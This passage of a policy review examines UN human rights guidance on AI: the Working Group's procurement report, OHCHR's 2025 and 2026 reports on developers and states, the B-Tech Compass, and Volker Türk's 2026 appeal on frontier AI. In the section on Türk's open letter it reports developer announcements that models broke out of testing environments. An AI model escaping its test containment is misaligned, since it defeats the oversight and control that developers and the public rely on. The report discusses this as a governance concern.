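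Other changes were mixed. The eight existing bans stayed in force, and a ninth took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Cooley reports that legislators also rejected a proposal to end registration for systems that providers classify as exempt from the high-risk rules. But legislators softened the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, even though the Working Group had identified a lack of knowledge as a central problem.

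### Buyers' leverage and general-purpose AI

In paragraph 28, the Working Group describes a serious obstacle to its own approach. Only a few large companies design and develop AI, which limits buyers' choices and often locks them into one vendor. An employer gains little by threatening to switch vendors if the rival tools run on the same model.

The Working Group says businesses should act together, since many of them buy from the same developers. Its examples are the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 members share tools and guidelines on AI ethics, and UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, which brings together companies that develop or deploy AI. The Working Group does not report that either group made a developer change a product, so these examples do not show that acting together works.

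Governments are better placed, because they can make the same demand in every tender and back it with law. In 2022, for example, Denmark's data protection regulator stopped primary schools in Helsingør from using Google's laptops and office software because of an unresolved risk that personal data would go to the company. An order like this gives the supplier a commercial reason to fix the problem, which a single school would struggle to do. Open-source models may also make buyers less dependent on large vendors, though buyers still need the skill to assess the models.

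The report's focus on narrow AI has dated quickly. By 2026, organisations were using general-purpose agents, which plan and do many kinds of work with little supervision. A human resources department might buy an agent to schedule interviews and later ask it to rank the candidates. This new use would not go through procurement, where someone would check for bias.

The best defence of the Working Group's approach is that a buyer can assess each use without assessing the whole model. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the guidance to the updated Dutch assessment, recommends this for general-purpose AI. It tells organisations to define concrete uses with goals, consider how else people might use the model and find ways to limit it to the intended uses. It also advises asking the supplier for documentation and, if possible, involving it in the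 assessment. Assessing each use would work for the interview scheduler if the department blocked it from ranking candidates, but it works less well for an agent whose appeal to buyers is that nobody has to specify its tasks in advance.

### Consent, and the text of the Guiding Principles

Meaningful prior consent is difficult to obtain from thousands of people. An employer could add a consent box to its application form, but an applicant who fears she won't get the job if she refuses does not choose freely. Benefit claimants have even less choice. In the Council, Jakulevičienė put the request more cautiously and encouraged companies to require consent "as much as possible", according to GCHRAGD.

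Consent would mean more if people who refused AI got a human decision instead. The Working Group cites a bill in the Philippines that would let people choose a human alternative to AI when suitable. An employer that uses AI to screen CVs would then have to keep enough staff to read those of applicants who opted out, which would cancel part of the saving that led it to buy the tool.

Neither the red lines nor the reversed burden of proof appears in the Guiding Principles, so a government could accept all 31 principles and still reject both recommendations. The Working Group's mandate allows it to recommend more than the text contains, and the reversed burden of proof has some basis in principle 26, which asks states to consider ways to reduce legal and practical barriers to remedy. An applicant who cannot inspect the model faces such a barrier. A small employer may be unable to inspect the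 model either, so the rule could make the employer liable for a fault it could not have found. However, that risk would give employers a strong reason to demand documentation before they buy.

The red lines are based more on human rights law than on the Guiding Principles. In March 2024, the General Assembly had already called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with that law. The Working Group goes further by deciding that predictive policing and real-time facial recognition can never comply, but it devotes only a short paragraph to this.

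### Responses from states and the problem of capacity

Most states that spoke in the Council on 19 June 2025 welcomed the report. Switzerland praised the call for red lines as bold and much needed, according to GCHRAGD. The United Kingdom said it expects all businesses to carry out human rights due diligence, which is weaker than requiring it by law. Pakistan agreed that the absence of red lines multiplies the risks but argued that transparency alone would not solve problems such as biased data. Russia said states should discuss universal rules for AI under the appropriate mandate and in the appropriate forum.

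China and India objected to what the Working Group had written about them. The Working Group had received reports that China uses facial recognition to identify dissenters and ethnic minorities, among other purposes. China replied that using the technology for public safety is common practice and that it has rules to protect privacy. The Working Group had also received reports of AI being used to identify human rights defenders in India. The Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, agreed in its *Statement by India during the Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group* (2025) that the Guiding Principles should be part of AI practice, but rejected this claim as unverified. India has a point, since the report gives no source that a reader could check. The Working Group may have had good reason to protect its informants, but it does not say so.

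Others thought the report did not go far enough. The Sikh Human Rights Group criticised it for relying on state regulation without proposing binding obligations for companies. Several states, including Bolivia, Chile and Malawi, supported legally binding rules on business and human rights. A treaty could help the applicant if it gave her a claim she could enforce in court, but governments would still need people able to investigate the tool.

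In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells (2025) makes this lack of capacity his main concern. He argues that states cannot effectively regulate AI procurement or deployment in the public sector without sufficient capacity. Officials who cannot judge a vendor's claims will gain little from a clause entitling them to more documents. Meanwhile, governments and businesses are accumulating AI systems that nobody has properly checked. He therefore calls for slower adoption until the necessary rules and institutions exist. The Working Group recommends training and guidance for procurement officials but does not ask governments to wait for them before buying.

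## 2025 and 2026: UN guidance for companies that build AI

OHCHR addressed the companies that build AI in A/HRC/59/32, presented at the same 2025 session of the Human Rights Council as the Working Group's report for buyers and users of AI. The OHCHR report stems from resolution 53/29 of July 2023, in which the Council encouraged businesses, "including technology companies", to implement the Guiding Principles. In June 2026 OHCHR published a second report, on what international law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. Neither report binds companies, but OHCHR's reading of the Guiding Principles carries weight because it is the UN's main human rights office.

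### From design to after release

According to *United Nations*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the 2025 report, OHCHR recommends that AI companies carry out human rights due diligence, consult the people they may affect, set up effective complaint channels and communicate openly about risks. The Guiding Principles already call for all this from every company, but a developer has to examine a different range of decisions.

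At the design stage, the developer decides what the system is for and can still change it easily. Training involves people who will never use the product. OHCHR draws attention to data enrichment workers, who label and clean the data for AI systems, often under exploitative conditions. Many work for contractors. If a developer sets prices or deadlines that a contractor can meet only by underpaying these workers, the developer contributes to the harm and can't claim to be only directly linked to it.

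Before release, the developer has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and what to tell its customers. After release, it should track whether its corrections work, and OHCHR specifically mentions doing this for measures against gender impacts. For example, a developer that retrained a model because it advised women to ask for lower salaries would need to test the new version for the same fault. Developers should also accept complaints from people who are not their customers, since a person harmed by a bank's or a ministry's system has no account with the developer.

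At an OHCHR consultation in November 2024, Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, warned that AI could worsen inequality and environmental harm unless governments and companies addressed structural problems in its development. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Senior EU and Global Governance Lead Frederike Kaltheuner Provides Expert* reproduces her contribution, which also raises "AI nationalism". A developer can assess its own data centre, but one company's due diligence cannot resolve larger problems such as a race between governments to build more of them.

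### Testing a model against human rights

Developers already test models for toxic language and bias and could present the results as human rights due diligence, but these tests may not be enough. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark with questions organised by human rights article, shows that common safety and fairness measures do not track compliance with codified rights, and that the most consequential failures pass conventional filters. For instance, a toxicity filter would not flag a model's polite advice to an official to reject an appeal without hearing the person concerned.

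*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) derives a testing method from the Guiding Principles. The evaluator first identifies tasks in which the model could plausibly harm human rights, then designs measures of the risk and analyses the impact in different uses. For example, if legal aid offices are likely to use a model to summarise asylum claims, the developer could measure how often the summaries omit evidence of persecution. It would then analyse the impact separately for offices where a lawyer checks every summary and offices where nobody does.

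The method adds likelihood to the severity criteria in the Guiding Principles, which helps a developer choose among many possible harms. But it examines only the model's outputs, not the supply chain, so a model could do well on every test even if the people who labelled its training data worked in abusive conditions. The tests also measure only what the model produces during testing, so the developer still needs evidence from actual use.

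### Misuse by customers and the influence of investors

A developer may sell a well-made image-recognition model to a customer who uses it to identify protesters. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says the developer should both adapt its own practices and use its leverage over the customer. The developer therefore can't meet its responsibility just by prohibiting surveillance in its terms of use.

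A developer's leverage depends heavily on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can look for signs of abuse and close accounts, although monitoring customers creates privacy risks. If it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work, it loses most of this control because it cannot recall the copies. Due diligence can then have much effect on misuse only before the weights are published.

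Investors also have leverage. OHCHR's 2025 report tells them to prioritize companies that respect human rights when they develop and use AI. OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021) is more demanding, since it says investors should consider human rights at every stage of investing and influence a company's choice of business model. For example, an investor could ask whether a chatbot company plans to earn money from personal details in its users' conversations, and would have more influence over that plan before investing than afterward.

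### The 2026 report: due diligence as a duty of states

The report on the AI life cycle, A/HRC/62/33, came out on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council mandated the report in resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 7 July 2025.

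"Due diligence" here means a standard of care that binds states under general international law, rather than the process that companies should follow under the Guiding Principles. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary from the University of Valladolid, explains that OHCHR traces this standard to cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. The standard requires a state to act on risks that it knows about or ought to know about. Since researchers have already documented biased and mistaken AI decisions, governments can no longer claim to be unaware of them.

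This is a firmer legal basis than the Guiding Principles provide for companies, but the analogy has weak points. Unlike smoke from a smelter, which has one source, an AI error may originate with a data broker, a developer or a deployer, each in a different country. OHCHR acknowledges this problem, describing "jurisdictional gaps" in which no state oversees the whole system. OHCHR also relies on a 2025 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the climate emergency as the most advanced judicial account of due diligence, but the United States, where several leading AI developers are based, has never ratified the convention that the court interprets.

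OHCHR's proposals would affect developers most directly through supervision. In higher-risk contexts, regulators should have powers to investigate companies and enforce the rules, including by requiring independent audits of high-risk systems, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, from CADE, a digital governance project. A regulator with these powers could demand information directly from a developer, whereas an employer has to go through its vendor. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that OHCHR wants data brokers and infrastructure providers regulated, which would help an investigator trace a fault back through the supply chain.

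The proposed public registries would cover AI systems in the public sector, but not private ones such as a bank's credit-scoring system. The Working Group recommended broader registration that included private deployers. OHCHR also wants governments to publish human rights impact assessments, which would let a journalist compare a ministry's predictions about a fraud-detection system with the system's actual record.

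People should be able to contest AI-assisted decisions, have a human review them and obtain an effective remedy. They would exercise these rights mainly against the authority that made the decision, but the rights would also put pressure on developers, because a welfare office, for example, cannot properly defend a decision if its supplier won't explain the system. OHCHR therefore recommends removing legal barriers such as "excessive" trade-secret claims. Courts and regulators would have to decide which claims are excessive.

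Finally, states should refrain from deploying AI, or prohibit particular uses, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. OHCHR applies this precautionary approach to law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and military applications. García Salamanca concludes that the approach effectively makes the state show that a system is safe, instead of making the people affected prove harm. It is still less strict than the Working Group's red lines, because a police force could try to show that it had made predictive policing safe enough, while the Working Group would prohibit the practice outright. OHCHR also covers military AI, which the Compact does not address because states limited it to the non-military domain.

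García Salamanca mainly criticises OHCHR for not explaining how anyone would enforce these obligations against a state that lacks the political will or technical capacity to meet them. The recommendations end with an invitation to use OHCHR's advisory services. OHCHR had already announced a helpdesk on business and human rights for governments, companies and civil society (UN News, 2025). Such services can help a regulator that lacks expertise, but they do not address a government's unwillingness to regulate.

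### A compass for lawmakers

OHCHR's B-Tech project has a guide for governments drafting technology laws, the *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*. The project was already developing it in 2022, when the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2022) described it as a way to check whether proposed rules and incentives fit the Guiding Principles. *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond* (Ebert, 2024), a Harvard paper written with support from the B-Tech team, set out the approach. The guide divides the work into four stages. The last column of the table applies them to a possible law requiring developers to assess a model before release.

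| Stage | Task for lawmakers | Assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Collect evidence, consult affected people and set an objective | Identify severe harms that are difficult to correct once many deployers have built products on a model |
| Find the gaps | Check existing laws and how well they work in practice | Find out whether data protection, labour and commercial law already oblige developers to look for these harms |
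| Choose the mix | Combine legal and voluntary measures in proportion to the risk | Require an assessment, add liability for neglecting it, and support it with technical standards |
| Design oversight | Provide for accountability | Let a regulator order audits and give affected people a way to complain |

The second stage could help lawmakers avoid duplicating an existing duty. For instance, data protection law may already require a company to examine how it uses personal data, but that examination might not cover a medical model that gives worse advice about rare diseases. Lawmakers could then fill this gap without rewriting the data rules.

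The Compass also tells lawmakers to distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, and to set priorities by severity. Laws that cover only the largest models fit poorly with this approach, because a small model that helps decide asylum claims can do graver harm than a large one that writes advertisements. A size threshold is easier to enforce, but a law based on the Guiding Principles would need another way to cover such small models.

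At a summit in Geneva in July 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and head of OHCHR, questioned why AI does not receive the same care as a new medicine, which goes through years of trials, regulatory review and market approval, according to Anadolu Agency's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*. Requiring approval before release would go beyond the due diligence in the Guiding Principles, under which the company itself decides whether to proceed after an assessment. Approval would also be harder to design for AI, because regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses.

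### Türk's appeal over frontier AI

Two months later, Türk addressed risks from the most advanced models. Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reported that on 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council he shared industry insiders' concerns about an "existential risk to humanity". He called for independent verification of AI safety and for red lines agreed between the governments that host AI companies and those in their supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

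In an open letter on 14 September, Türk called self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". He asked host countries to verify AI capabilities and require human rights due diligence and reports of serious incidents. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) discusses the letter alongside announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments.

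Those incidents show that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, so a duty that begins at release begins too late. The Guiding Principles' due diligence covers new activities as well as products, so a risky test would need its own assessment. Under principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A catastrophe would come first on both counts. But a developer needs to estimate likelihood as well as severity to decide how much to spend on an unlikely catastrophe compared with discrimination that is already happening.

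Türk wrote that the few states hosting leading AI companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. The Guiding Principles only partly support this claim. According to the commentary to principle 2, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor prohibits them from doing so. A host government could still require an assessment before release without regulating conduct abroad, because the developer would do the assessment at home.

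The political obstacles are greater. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reported that Türk had won a second term in July against opposition from Russia and the United States. He identified companies in the United States and China as the leaders in frontier AI, and urged the two countries to align their approaches so that competition would not produce a "race to the bottom". He also wanted governments to work through multilateral institutions. The General Assembly had created two for AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance.

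Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments also regulate. Outside evaluation could provide some of the verification he wants, but a company that volunteers for it can also withdraw or limit what the evaluators see.

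### Company commitments and evidence of practice

Türk says technology companies "must" follow the Guiding Principles, according to UN News (2026). As a statement of law, this is too strong, so for now much depends on what companies choose to do. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021) found that a growing number of technology companies, but not all, had published human rights commitments that explicitly referred to the Guiding Principles. Facebook, Google and Microsoft helped form the Global Network Initiative, which produces tools for assessing human rights risks in new technologies, according to Sustainable Brands.

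A commitment or a membership is evidence of a developer's policy, but evidence of its practice would be a published assessment that identified a particular model, the people at risk from it, the faults the developer found and the changes it made.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social and environmental impact, reviewed the ethical AI practices of 200 large technology firms and noted a lack of information on human rights impact assessments, Sustainable Investor reported. It asked companies to disclose the results because outsiders need them to understand who is affected and which risks require action. Some companies may carry out assessments and keep them private, but outsiders cannot check.

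Investors have begun to press for more. The Alliance has convened a coalition on ethical AI that includes 64 investors managing US$11.3 trillion. Sustainable Brands reported that Luda Svystunova, head of social research at the investment firm Amundi, told the 2025 UN Forum on Business and Human Rights that human rights experts need to work more directly with AI developers because it is so hard to see how AI works. An assessment is unlikely to change a model if the policy staff who write it never meet the engineers.

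Outsiders may learn little about the military use of AI even when they ask. On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of generative AI in military contexts. Amnesty International's *Global* reports that OpenAI replied a week later and that Anthropic had not responded by the time of publication. Anthropic may still have assessed the risks, and OpenAI's letter is not a substitute for a published assessment of a particular model and its military uses.
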